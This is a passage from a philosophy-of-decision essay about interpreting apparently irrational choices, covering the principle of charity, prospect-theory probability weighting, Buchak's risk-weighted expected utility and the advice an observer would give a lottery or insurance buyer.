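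They draw much of their evidence from research on everyday reasoning. In one study, psychologists asked people whether a hospital with about 15 births a day or one with about 45 was more likely to have an unusual proportion of boys. The answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples vary more, but people tended to think there was no difference. In another study, people learned that a student had a very good sense of humour and predicted that his grades would be extremely high, as if humour were as good a guide to grades as an intelligence test. In both studies, psychologists could describe both how people were reasoning and which rule they failed to apply. People also got better at such problems with training in statistics, which would be surprising if some hidden belief or aim had made their original answers right.

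Thagard and Nisbett admit that the case for charity is stronger when we interpret choices, because so many beliefs and desires can lie behind an action that some of them may well justify it. Critics of betting experiments often say that people who bet badly want amusement or self-esteem rather than money. Thagard and Nisbett accept that this may be true but want separate evidence for it. The friend in the phone shop could get some by asking the woman whether she would still buy a ticket if she couldn't look at it until after the draw. If she would, she isn't buying it for a week of daydreams.

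The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that it is simpler to assume people reason correctly and to attribute their errors to interference, much as linguists assume that a speaker knows her grammar even when she stumbles over a sentence. This works well if the errors are scattered. Thagard and Nisbett answer that if people keep making the same few errors, we would have to invent a new kind of interference for each one, and it becomes simpler to say they follow a slightly wrong rule. They also doubt the comparison with grammar, because nearly everyone speaks their own language competently, while students without statistical training differ widely in how well they reason about chance.

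Grüne-Yanoff makes a similar case about explaining actions. He thinks that an explanation must show how someone's beliefs and desires led her to act, but need not show that she reasoned well. In an experiment by Peter Wason and Diana Shapiro, people saw four cards showing A, B, 2 and 3. Each card had a letter on one side and a number on the other. They had to say which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with an A had an even number on the other side. Most chose only the A. They should have chosen the 3 as well, since an A on its back would break the rule. We can explain their choice by saying that they reasoned forwards from "there is an A" to "there should be an even number", but not backwards from "the number is odd" to "there should be no A". This explanation doesn't suggest that there was a good reason not to turn over the 3.

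His other main example is less convincing. In southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, mothers in the same village tended to have the same breastfeeding habits. But the share who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and more infants died where fewer mothers breastfed. Grüne-Yanoff says that mothers simply imitated each other, when they could have noticed that fewer babies were dying in other villages. But copying one's neighbours is often sensible when one doesn't know any better, and a new mother could not easily compare death rates between villages. The records also mention a woman from northern Germany who kept breastfeeding after she moved to Bavaria and faced condemnation and threats. Grüne-Yanoff thinks that such pressure was too rare to explain the pattern. The card experiment is better evidence for his view because nobody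 was threatening the participants and they had all the information they needed.

If we can understand people even when they reason badly, we must have some way of following bad reasoning. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1989 that we do it by simulation. We imagine being in the other person's situation with her beliefs and desires, and ascribe to her whatever we then find ourselves feeling or deciding. He used a story from Kahneman and Tversky about two men who reach the airport half an hour late for different flights. One learns that his plane left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone says the second man will be more upset. Both men expected to miss their planes and did, so it is hard to find a principle of rational choice that explains the difference. We know the answer because we can imagine how we would feel.

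Simulation would explain why we find some errors much easier to understand than others. Thagard and Nisbett quote the philosopher Stephen Stich, who said that we can comfortably describe someone's beliefs and desires when she makes errors we can imagine making ourselves, and that we fail only when we can't imagine making them. Simulation would also explain why we can't understand the man who turns on radios. We can imagine turning on a radio, but when we imagine doing it without wanting to hear anything, we find no wish to do it.

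If we understand people by using our imagination, whether a choice is intelligible depends partly on the observer. A gambler who buys lottery tickets and someone who has never felt their appeal may each find the other's choice senseless. By contrast, everyone can use the same axioms to check whether a set of preferences is consistent. An observer who relies on imagination can fail to understand a choice merely because her own life has been different, so she should ask more questions before concluding that there is nothing to understand.

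Davidson had a reply to all such appeals to error. He wrote that "charity is forced on us". We can see that the people in the card experiment made a mistake only because so much else about them makes sense. They could read the cards, understood the instructions, and were trying to test the rule. If none of that had been true, we would have had no reason to think they were reasoning badly about a rule, or reasoning at all.

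Thagard and Nisbett's treatment of contradictions partly supports him. They argue that we should take Hegel at his word when he says that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment, because he was deliberately challenging the law of contradiction. But we can do this only because we have learned from the rest of his writing what he means by "not", and we could not have learned it if he had contradicted himself in every sentence. They also cite the philosopher Colin McGinn, however, who argued that we can make a start on someone's beliefs by seeing which objects affect her, without first assuming that most of her beliefs are true. That would give us some idea of what her beliefs are about, but little idea of how she reasons from them.

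So an interpreter does need a background of things the person gets right. In the lottery example, the woman knows what a lottery is, wants to be rich, and buys a ticket because it might win. All of this can be true even if she gives long odds too much weight every week of her life. Davidson's argument limits how many things a person can get wrong at once. It doesn't show that her mistakes about any one subject must be rare, or that what she gets right must include expected utility theory.

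### Ideal counterparts and regular mistakes

Buchak's method of interpreting people through their ideal counterparts works well when mistakes are rare. For example, the preferences of a runner who occasionally oversleeps are close to only one consistent set. Regular mistakes are harder to interpret, because a person who makes them may resemble more than one consistent person equally well.

In Allais's choices, a woman prefers a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets out of a hundred, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. But she also prefers a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. Let nothing have a utility of 0 for her, $2,500 a utility of 1, and $2,400 a utility of u. If she maximises expected utility, her first preference means that

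u > 0.33 × 1 + 0.66 × u

so u is more than 0.33 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.971. Her second preference means that 0.33 × 1 > 0.34 × u, so u is less than 0.971. We can make her consistent by changing either preference. One counterpart chooses the $2,400 both times and the other chooses the $2,500 both times. Each differs from her in one choice out of two, so we can't say which is closer, and they put different values on the money.

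The values are close in this case, but they can be far apart. The woman who won't wait until tomorrow for an extra $10 also has two counterparts who would keep to their plans. One always waits the extra day and the other never does. For the one who never waits, each day's delay must reduce the value of money by at least 9 per cent. At that rate, if every dollar matters equally to her, $100 in thirty days is worth less than $6 today. Again, each counterpart differs from the real woman in only one choice. We would all say that the patient counterpart is more like her, because hardly anyone would give up $100 next month for $6 now. We know this from our experience of people, not from the axioms, so we have used the principle of humanity to choose the counterpart.

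Buchak allows for this by suggesting three ways to understand "closest". The closest counterpart may be the one whose preferences differ least from the person's own, the one who keeps the values she would endorse when thinking clearly, or the one who best fits everything else we know about her, including what she says. What she would endorse when thinking clearly would probably settle the choice about the extra $10, because on reflection most people would rather be patient. But it may not settle Allais's choices, because a person can think hard about both of her preferences and still want to keep them. Her dread of giving up a sure thing and ending up with nothing is the best explanation we have of what she did, but neither counterpart has that dread, because neither treats a certain prize as special.

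Buchak also points out that an interpreter who uses this method can say that someone's preferences sometimes fail to match her beliefs and desires, but not that her beliefs or desires are themselves inconsistent. She considers several ways around this. Perhaps everyone has consistent beliefs and desires underneath, though Buchak finds this less plausible. Or perhaps we should rely on a special set of preferences, and infer what a person believes from the small bets she is willing to make. This would work badly for someone who overweights small chances, because a lottery ticket is a small bet. Or, if a person's preferences divide naturally into some that are close to one counterpart and some that are close to another, we might say that she is of two minds. This suits the woman who is patient about next month and impatient about today, but her friend still wouldn't know which of the two minds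 to advise.

Sometimes an interpreter using the method will find nothing to correct. If the woman's purchases of insurance and lottery tickets fit the utility curve that Friedman and Savage proposed, her choices are already consistent, and she is her own closest counterpart. An interpreter who tries to change as few of her preferences as possible will never consider whether she is just bad at judging odds.

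Buchak thinks that psychological research can help interpreters find the right counterpart. If people expect to receive $2,000, they treat anything less as a loss. Suppose that this leads them to underestimate how much they would value $1,500. An interpreter who knew this could give the counterpart a higher utility for $1,500. But psychologists might instead find that people have no stable beliefs and desires, only different ones for each way of describing a choice, and then there would be no counterpart to find. In either case, Buchak leaves the regular mistake out of her account of what the person believes and wants, though she says it may belong elsewhere in a theory of action. That is reasonable if we only want a list of beliefs and desires, but we need to include the mistake to explain why someone bought a ticket.

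### One theory for understanding and another for advice

The other option Buchak mentions is to interpret people with a descriptive theory that includes their regular mistakes, and to advise them with expected utility theory.

Suppose the woman in the phone shop knows that she has a one-in-twenty chance of breaking her $800 phone, and that every dollar matters equally to her. She is willing to pay $90 for insurance because she treats a chance of 0.05 as if it were 0.12, which makes the insurance seem worth $96 (0.12 × $800). An interpreter whose descriptive theory includes this habit can say that her belief about the odds is correct and her desire for money is ordinary. Her adviser can then use the true odds, at which the insurance is worth only $40, and tell her not to buy it. An interpreter who assumed that she maximises expected utility and knew that she believed the true odds would have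 to say that she minds a broken phone at least as much as losing $1,800, and would advise her to buy the insurance.

This only works if the numbers in the descriptive theory stand for beliefs and desires. Buchak notes that descriptive theorists mostly want compact models that predict choices, and are less concerned with what the parts of a model stand for. The weights in these models often don't behave like probabilities. The woman might give a weight of 0.12 to breaking her phone and 0.80 to not breaking it, which add up to 0.92, although one or the other is certain to happen. The interpreter in the example could treat the weight as separate from her belief because he had already assumed that she knew the odds. Without that assumption, the same purchase would also have fitted a woman who weighs chances correctly but thinks she is clumsy. That woman would need to hear the real odds, while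 one who already knows them needs to be told to take them seriously.

Bermúdez considers a proposal of this kind and rejects it. According to Buchak's review of his book, he thinks the uses of decision theory depend on one another too closely for each to have its own theory. He argues that we ought to make our judgements of probability and value fit a theory's axioms only because we deliberate from those judgements. So a theory gives us no grounds for judging choices unless people can also use it to make them. He also argues that we have reason to deliberate with a decision theory because it makes our everyday ideas of belief and desire precise. But we use the same ideas to explain what people do, so if the theory captures them, it should also explain and predict rational behaviour. If he is right, an adviser can't give up expected utility theory as an account of how people act and still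 recommend it to them.

Buchak doubts that decision theory's purposes are this tightly connected. If they were, a theory that failed at one should fail at all of them, yet Bermúdez himself discusses versions of decision theory that people can use to guide their own choices but others can't use to assess those choices. Buchak also suggests that the same ideas of belief and desire may need different assumptions for different purposes. Someone predicting what a woman will do in a new situation has to assume something about how she will choose, but the woman herself may have to treat that question as open while she decides.

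Bermúdez's argument faces a further difficulty in the phone shop case. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that a theory fit for deliberation should explain *rational* behaviour, and the woman's purchase may not be rational. Her interpreter and her adviser both talk about what she believes and wants, and they mean the same things by it. They differ only over how those beliefs and desires lead to a choice, because the interpreter is describing how she chooses and the adviser is describing how she should. This is what we would expect on Lewis's later view. If we know what beliefs and desires are from what they usually do in human beings, and they usually lead to somewhat faulty decisions, then an accurate account of the faults should help us work out what someone believes and wants.

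A descriptive theory alone is still not enough to make someone intelligible. It could perfectly predict the behavior of the man with the radios. An interpreter who relied only on it would record a strong desire for radios to be on, and an adviser who trusted the interpreter would help the man find more radios. A friend would want to know what he gets out of having them on before helping him.

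## How do people overweight small probabilities, and is it irrational?

The advice against the phone insurance was based on the assumption that the woman treats a chance of 0.05 as if it were 0.12. Psychologists have good evidence that many people do something similar, and they have measured roughly how strong the habit is. Whether it is irrational is harder to settle, because it can lead a person to buy a lottery ticket, to switch in Allais's choices, or to pay more for the worse of two gambles, and someone could excuse the first two but not the third.

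### Measuring the weights

For their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people to choose between a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds and a sure 5 pounds. The gamble also pays 5 pounds on average, but 72 per cent preferred it, much as people do when they buy a lottery ticket. Another problem, also given to 72 people, offered a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000 pounds or a sure loss of 5. Here 83 per cent chose the sure loss, much as people do when they buy insurance.

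The first result is surprising if money brings less satisfaction the more of it one has. In that case 5,000 pounds is worth less than a thousand times as much as 5 pounds, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of it should look like a poor exchange for a sure 5. Let v be the value a person puts on a gain and w the weight she gives to a chance. If she prefers the gamble, then

w(0.001) × v(5,000) > v(5)

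and since v(5) is more than a thousandth of v(5,000), the weight must be more than 0.001. An observer could still follow Friedman and Savage and suppose that her utility curve bends the other way at 5,000 pounds. To decide between these explanations, he would need to see how she values many different chances of the same prize.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, collected this kind of evidence from 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory. A computer displayed a gamble, its odds and its average payout, together with seven sure amounts. The student said whether she preferred each amount to the gamble, then did the same for seven more amounts in a narrower range. The point at which she switched gave her *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount she valued as much as the gamble. For gambles on winning or losing $100, the median certainty equivalents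 were as follows.

| | 5 per cent chance | 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | Worth $14 (average $5) | Worth $78 (average $95) |
| Losing $100 | As bad as losing $8 (average $5) | As bad as losing $84 (average $95) |

People paid too much for a small chance of a gain and too little for a large chance. They would also pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of losing, but when a loss was nearly certain, they preferred to gamble on escaping it. Of the 25 students tested, 22 showed all four tendencies. Individual answers were noisy, though, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between a student's valuations of the same gambles on different days.

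Ignorance of the odds is unlikely to explain these results, since the screen showed the average payout. Carelessness about imaginary money doesn't seem to explain them either. The students received $25 whatever they chose, but Tversky and Kahneman cite a study by the economist Colin Camerer in which several hundred people gave essentially the same answers whether or not they played the gambles for real.

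To summarise the data, Tversky and Kahneman used a weighting function with a single adjustable number, g:

w(p) = p^g ÷ (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. The further g falls below 1, the more the function raises small chances and lowers large ones. The median value of g for gains was 0.61. For a 1 per cent chance, 0.01^0.61 is about 0.060 and 0.99^0.61 is about 0.994. Their sum is 1.054, and raising that to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.090. The weight is then 0.060 ÷ 1.090, or about 0.055, more than five times the stated probability. The same calculation gives the other weights below.

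| Stated chance of a gain | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.055 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

For losses, the median g was 0.69, which gives a 5 per cent chance a weight of 0.11. The weight of 0.12 for the woman in the phone shop is therefore fairly typical.

The weight for 1 per cent is less certain than the others, because Tversky and Kahneman say only that the formula fits reasonably well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. Their students valued two gambles with a 1 per cent chance of winning, giving median prices of $10 for a $200 prize and $12 for a $400 prize. Using Tversky and Kahneman's estimate that a gain of x dollars is worth x^0.88, the formula predicts about $7.40 and $14.90. It correctly predicts prices above the average payoffs of $2 and $4, but it isn't precise. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly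 overweight still smaller chances or ignore them altogether, so we can't use the formula to work out how much weight someone gives to a one-in-many-millions chance of a jackpot.

### Reading the odds and learning them

The 1979 results have held up well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the original questions, changing little except the currency. They reproduced 94 per cent of the results, though some effects were weaker than in 1979.

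In all these studies people read the odds. Outside the laboratory we usually have to learn them from experience, and then we can underweight small probabilities instead. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues described gambles to one group of people. Another group was told nothing about the odds but could draw outcomes from each option on a computer for as long as they liked before choosing. One choice was between a sure 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of 32. The gamble was taken by 48 per cent of those who read the description and 20 per cent of those who sampled. When the points were losses, 64 per cent of the readers accepted a sure loss of 3 to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, compared with 28 per cent of the samplers.

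The samplers chose as if the rare outcome deserved less weight than its probability. This is largely because many of them had hardly seen it. The typical person drew about 15 outcomes, seven or eight from each option. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 32 has a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the 32. She may be giving the right weight to the odds she experienced.

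An interpreter therefore needs to know how a person learned about a risk. The woman in the phone shop might overweight the odds printed on her lottery ticket but underweight the chance of breaking her phone because she has never broken one.

### Why the habit is understandable

Tversky and Kahneman explain the weights by comparing them with how we respond to amounts. We notice a change less the further it is from our starting point, so the first $100 of a gain makes more difference to us than the tenth. Chances have two starting points, impossibility and certainty. Going from no chance of a prize to a 10 per cent chance lets a person hope for it, and going from 90 per cent to certainty ends her worry. Going from 30 to 40 per cent does neither. This explanation makes it easy to imagine weighting chances this way ourselves, which is what an interpreter who follows the principle of humanity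 looks for. But it does not explain why people should respond to chances like this.

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that overweighting small probabilities makes good use of limited time. Most decisions have too many possible outcomes to consider, so they suppose that a person imagines a few and averages them. If she imagined each outcome as often as it really happens, she would usually overlook rare disasters. They give the example of Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, where the thrill of surviving has a utility of 1 and dying has a utility of minus one billion. Because five out of six imagined games end well, she would have to imagine 51 games to refuse at least 99.99 per cent of the time. If the danger is a one-in-a-million chance of dying on a motorcycle without a helmet,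 she would need to imagine nearly 700,000 rides to have an even chance of thinking of a fatal one.

She can do much better by imagining outcomes more often when a lot depends on them. Lieder and colleagues show that, for a given number of imagined outcomes, the estimate varies least if she imagines each outcome in proportion to

p × |u − average u|

where p is the outcome's probability and u its utility. In any gamble with two outcomes, this product is the same for both, so she would imagine each of them half the time, however unlikely one of them was. When she adds up the results, she gives less weight to whatever she has imagined too often. With only a few imagined outcomes, the correction is incomplete and her estimate leans towards the extremes. But it varies much less from one occasion to the next than an unbiased estimate would, so she makes fewer terrible decisions.

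She can't follow this rule exactly, because she would already have to know the average she is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest that memory provides a substitute. We remember an event more strongly the further it was from what we are used to. A gambler who has lost a dollar 1,345 times and won $1,000 once may be about as likely to recall the win as a loss. They cite experiments in which people remembered extreme outcomes better than moderate ones that had occurred equally often, and gave the extreme ones more weight in their choices. This is compatible with the neglect of rare outcomes in Hertwig's experiment, because a person can't remember a win she has never had.

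This is a good explanation of why someone who must often decide quickly would have the habit, but a weaker defence of any particular choice. The students in 1992 did not need to imagine anything, since each gamble had two outcomes and the computer had already worked out the average. A friend could still work out that the woman's ticket was a bad buy and tell her so, even if the habit that led her to buy it has also kept her off motorcycles. But to call her choice irrational, the friend needs a norm that it breaks.

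### Allais's choices

The norm at issue in Allais's choices is independence. With a hundred numbered tickets, the four options are:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 34 | Tickets 35 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| First choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, safer | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

Kahneman and Tversky put these problems to people in 1979, with the amounts in Israeli pounds. In the first, 82 per cent took the sure 2,400, and in the second, 83 per cent took the chance of 2,500. Most people therefore switched from the 2,400 to the chance of 2,500. Kahneman and Tversky reported that 61 per cent did, but the figure would have to be at least 65 per cent if the same people had answered both problems, so the two groups can't have been exactly the same.

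The 1992 weights produce the switch even if every dollar matters equally. In the second choice, a 33 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.334 and a 34 per cent chance 0.339, so the riskier option is worth about $836 and the safer one about $815. In the first choice, the riskier option offers a 99 per cent chance of at least $2,400, which gets a weight of only 0.912, and a 33 per cent chance of $100 more. The 1 per cent chance of getting nothing therefore lowers the option's value by nearly 9 per cent, to about 0.912 × 2,400 + 0.334 × 100, or $2,221, which is well below the sure $2,400.

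People with experience of handling money seem to do this too. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a version that depended on how the Dow Jones index would move by the next day, with no stated odds. In one problem, 68 per cent preferred a sure $25,000 to a gamble that might pay $75,000 or nothing. In another, which removed a $25,000 payment common to both options, 77 per cent preferred the chance of $75,000. Fifty-three per cent of the managers made both choices and so violated independence.

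The argument against people who switch is that, whichever ticket comes up, they have no reason to choose differently in the two problems. But they have to choose before they know which ticket it will be. Philosophers disagree mainly about whether people in that position can rationally care that only one of the four options rules out getting nothing.

### Paying more for a worse gamble

Hardly anyone defends violating *stochastic dominance*. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, says that one gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it offers at least as good a chance of reaching that level. He cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's suggestion that respect for dominance may be the only thing all reasonable decision theories have in common.

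The 1979 form of prospect theory gives each outcome a weight that depends only on its own probability, and this can break the rule. Take one gamble that pays $100 with a 2 per cent chance, and another that pays $100 with a 1 per cent chance and $99 with a further 1 per cent chance. The first is plainly better, since it is the second with a dollar added to one of the prizes. But if we use the 1992 weights in the 1979 way, and count every dollar equally, we get

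$100 at 2%: 0.081 × 100 = 8.1

$100 at 1% and $99 at 1%: 0.055 × 100 + 0.055 × 99 = 11.0

Splitting one small chance into two has raised the total weight from 0.081 to 0.11, because the function exaggerates each of them separately.

Kahneman and Tversky saw the problem and called such consequences normatively unacceptable. Their answer was an editing stage, in which people simplify their options. If someone can see that one gamble dominates another, she discards the worse one and never compares 8.1 with 11.0. This is plausible as psychology, but it preserves dominance at the expense of transitivity. Suppose she is offered a sure $9.50. She prefers the split gamble to the $9.50, because 11.0 is more than 9.5, and the $9.50 to the $100 gamble, because 9.5 is more than 8.1. Yet when she sees the two gambles side by side, she prefers the $100 gamble, so her preferences are circular.

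The Australian economist John Quiggin found a better solution in 1982. He ranked a gamble's outcomes and applied the weighting function to the chance of doing *at least* as well as each one. An outcome's weight is then

w(chance of this outcome or better) − w(chance of something strictly better)

In the split gamble, $100 is the best prize and keeps its weight of 0.055. The $99 prize gets a weight of w(0.02) − w(0.01) = 0.081 − 0.055 = 0.026. The gamble is now worth about 8.08, just below the 8.11 of the gamble that dominates it. Easwaran explains that the method always respects dominance as long as the function keeps rising, because every outcome then has a positive weight, so improving any outcome raises the total.

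Quiggin's weights also limit overweighting to unlikely outcomes near the top or bottom of the range. With g at 0.61, a 1 per cent chance of the best prize gets a weight of 0.055, but a 1 per cent chance of a middling prize, with an even chance of something better, gets about 0.005. This is close to what Lieder and colleagues would expect from someone who thinks most about the extremes.

Tversky and Kahneman adopted Quiggin's method in 1992, applying it separately to gains and losses. They acknowledge that the new theory cannot explain their earlier finding that people choose dominated gambles when the description makes the dominance hard to see. Quiggin's weights therefore make people look a little more consistent than they are. An interpreter who wants to predict mistakes may regret the change, but it shows that a person can overweight small chances without ever preferring less to more.

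### Buchak's defence

Buchak uses the same mathematics as a theory of what people may rationally prefer, with a function r for a person's attitude to risk. For a gamble with two outcomes, in which the better one has probability p, its *risk-weighted expected utility* is

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The person values a gamble by starting with the worse outcome, which she can count on, and adding the possible improvement multiplied by r(p), the weight she gives to a chance p of getting it. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak compares Eulalie, who maximises expected utility, with Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². For an even chance of 100 or 0, Eulalie's value is 50 and Rhoda's is 0.5² × 100 = 25. Rhoda knows that the coin is fair and wants the prize as much as Eulalie does, but she cares more about what happens if she loses.

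Buchak thinks that taking the means to one's ends requires less than expected utility theorists suppose. As Easwaran puts her argument, improving any possible outcome must make a gamble better, but not necessarily in proportion to that outcome's probability. Early theorists could defend proportionality on the grounds that a gambler's average winnings approach the expected value over many plays. Buchak notes that this argument has fallen out of favour, and it has little force for someone who will draw only one ticket.

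Her theory allows the switch in Allais's choices. Suppose someone values every dollar equally and is mildly cautious, with r(p) = p^1.2. The risky option in the first choice is worth about $2,398 to them, so they take the sure $2,400. In the second choice, the chance of $2,500 is worth about $661 and the chance of $2,400 about $658, so they take the chance of $2,500. But the same person would not buy a lottery ticket, because they give a 1 per cent chance of a prize a weight of 0.004, less than half its probability. A defence of Allais's choices therefore does not by itself justify buying the ticket.

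We can defend buying the ticket by using an r that is high for small chances, such as the 1992 weighting function. That function rises from 0 to 1 without a break, which is all Buchak requires of r. Someone with this attitude to risk would value a 1 per cent chance of $200 at $11. She would also pay $90 for full cover on an $800 phone with a 5 per cent chance of breaking. The better outcome, an intact phone, has a 95 per cent chance but a weight of 0.79. That leaves a weight of 0.21 for a broken phone, which makes the cover worth about $165 to her. The same attitude to risk explains both purchases, and neither is irrational by Buchak's norm.

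But Buchak's defence does not cover everything that Tversky and Kahneman found. She applies the same function r to gains and losses, so a person who gives a 50 per cent chance of winning a weight below one half would have to give a 50 per cent chance of losing a weight above one half. Yet according to Tversky and Kahneman, all 25 of their students gave both a weight below one half. Someone whose choice changes when a friend describes the same amounts of money as losses rather than gains is inconsistent by Buchak's standard too.

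### Who still calls it irrational?

The philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs both argue, against Buchak, that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Pettigrew treats the value a person gives to an option as an estimate of how well it will turn out. Buchak illustrates his argument with a fair coin. A bet on heads and a bet on tails each pay 100 or nothing, and not betting pays 50. Eulalie values all three options at 50, while Rhoda values the bets at 25 each. If the coin lands heads, Eulalie is out by 50 on each bet, and her squared errors add up to 5,000. Rhoda is out by 75 on one bet and 25 on the other, and her squared errors add up to 6,250. The totals are the same if the coin lands tails, so Rhoda's estimates, taken together, are less accurate either way.

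Buchak replies that Rhoda is trying to rank her options, not to estimate anything, and that she will choose not to bet, which is a perfectly good option. Adding up squared errors also treats errors about good and bad outcomes as equally serious, but Rhoda thinks it matters more to be right about the bad ones. This seems a fair answer, because the scoring method assumes the equal treatment that Rhoda rejects. Buchak accepts that she can then no longer describe a rational person as trying to value her options accurately in Pettigrew's sense. Pettigrew is more lenient about actual choices than his conclusion suggests, since he thinks we can redescribe the outcomes so that Rhoda counts as maximising expected utility after all.

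Briggs's objection about choices over time applies directly to the tickets. Suppose a woman uses the 1992 weights and prefers a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether her ticket is among the first 34, and to pay her $1 for listening. She foresees that if the answer were yes, she would face a choice between a sure $2,400 and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. With her weights the gamble would be worth only about $2,105, so she would take the sure money. She refuses the offer because listening would amount to swapping her preferred gamble for the 34 per cent chance of $2,400 plus a sure dollar. Yet she could have taken the dollar, listened, and stuck to the $2,500 gamble whatever she heard, which would have left her a dollar better off than she is now.

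Buchak's answer depends on what we think a person is. If the woman is a series of selves, each of whom can decide only for the moment, then she can't choose today what she will do after hearing the answer, any more than she could choose it for a stranger. So she can't follow the plan that would have earned her the dollar. If she is one person who can make a plan and keep to it, then she should take the dollar and stick to her gamble. Either way, she doesn't turn down anything better that she could have had. Buchak thinks it is a mistake to combine the two views by denying that the woman can bind her later self and then blaming her for not doing so.

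Someone who overweights small chances will sometimes be willing to turn down free information, which is still a real drawback. Briggs adds the practical difficulty that Eulalie can break a complicated decision into parts, value each part once and combine the values, but Rhoda can't, because the value of a part depends on what else might happen. Buchak concedes that her theory has drawbacks of this kind, but a way of deciding can be inconvenient without being inconsistent.

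Even if Buchak is right, an adviser may still be able to call buying the ticket unreasonable. Buchak distinguishes between consistent and reasonable preferences, as we do with beliefs, which may all fit together and still ignore the evidence. If expected utility is the only rational norm, only one attitude to risk is allowed, so nobody needs to ask which of the allowed attitudes are reasonable. Buchak allows many, and raises that question without settling it. Suppose a woman gives a 1 per cent chance of winning a weight of one half. Her r can still rise steadily from 0 to 1, so she breaks none of Buchak's rules, but she would pay $100 for a 1 per cent chance of $200. A friend couldn't accuse her of inconsistency, and would have to persuade her that it is unreasonable to give so much weight to such a small chance of $200.

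## What does an observer get wrong by assuming that people maximise expected utility?

Suppose a woman pays $5.50 for a ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $100, and that $5.50 is her certainty equivalent for the ticket. The ticket returns $1 on average. An observer who sees only the price and the odds can explain her purchase in at least three ways.

If he assumes that she knows the odds and maximises expected utility, he has to conclude that $100 is worth a hundred times as much to her as $5.50, although it is only about eighteen times as much money. He might suppose that x dollars have a utility of x^a for her. Then

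5.5^a = 0.01 × 100^a

and a is about 1.59. Her utility curve is sharply convex, meaning that it gets steeper as the amounts grow, so each extra dollar is worth more to her than the one before.

He could suppose instead that every dollar matters equally to her and that she knows the odds, but that she gives a 1 per cent chance a weight of 0.055, as the 1992 weighting function does. The ticket is then worth 0.055 × $100, or $5.50, to her. He could also suppose that every dollar matters equally to her and she weighs chances correctly, but she wrongly believes that the ticket has a 5.5 per cent chance of winning, which also makes it worth $5.50 to her.

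The observer could choose between the three explanations by changing the odds, for example by asking what she would pay for a 50 per cent chance of $100. If her utility is convex, her price z satisfies z^1.59 = 0.5 × 100^1.59, so she would pay about $65. If she overweights small chances, the same weighting function gives a 50 per cent chance a weight of 0.42, so she would pay $42. If she is only wrong about the ticket, she would pay $50. Offering her a bigger prize at the original odds wouldn't help him choose, because on all three explanations she would pay $11 for a 1 per cent chance of $200.

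| | 1% chance of $100 | 50% chance of $100 | 99% chance of $100 | What a friend should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loves large prizes | $5.50 | $65 | $99 | Leave her alone |
| She overweights small chances | $5.50 | $42 | $91 | Question the weighting |
| She is wrong about the odds | $5.50 | $50 | $99 | Tell her the odds |

The observer can't derive these predictions from the one price alone. He has also chosen a power curve from among many convex curves, used a weighting function based on other people's choices, and assumed that a woman who misjudges tickets doesn't misjudge coins.

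These explanations differ more in the advice they call for than in the prices they predict. If she loves large prizes that much, the ticket is worth what she paid, and a friend has nothing to correct. If she overweights the chance, the friend can ask whether she wants to treat one chance in a hundred as if it were more than five in a hundred. She may say yes, and on Buchak's view that need not be irrational. If she has the odds wrong, the friend can tell her what they are, and she will stop paying more than $1.

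An observer who always assumes that a person maximises expected utility and has correct beliefs will never question how she weights probabilities or tell her the odds. He may also harm her. Suppose he manages her money, decides that she loves large prizes, and pays $60 for a 50 per cent chance of $100. Each such gamble loses her $10 on average. If she in fact overweights small chances instead, she would have paid no more than $42 for it.

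He could find out whether she is wrong about the odds by offering her a choice between the ticket and a draw from an urn of 1,000 balls, with the same $100 prize. If she believes that the ticket has a 1 per cent chance, she will prefer the urn once it holds more than 10 winning balls. If she believes that the chance is 5.5 per cent, she will prefer the urn only once it holds more than 55. Overweighting small chances would not change either threshold, because she would overweight the ticket's chance and the urn's alike. But people rarely face such choices outside a laboratory, so economists who study real purchases usually cannot use this test.

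### Insurance deductibles

A deductible is the part of an insurance claim that customers pay themselves. A policy with a low deductible costs more, so someone's choice of deductible reveals something about how they handle risk. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) studied 4,170 American households that had bought car and home insurance from the same company. Each household chose three deductibles: one for collisions, one for other damage to the car, such as theft or storms, and one for the home. The company's records listed the price each household was offered for every available deductible. The economists estimated each household's chance of making a claim from more than a million yearly records for each kind of insurance.

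More than half of the households chose a deductible below $500 for theft, storms and the like. Lowering the deductible from $500 to $250 cost $30 a year on average. The average chance of a claim was 2.1 per cent, so the lower deductible saved a typical household only about $5 a year.

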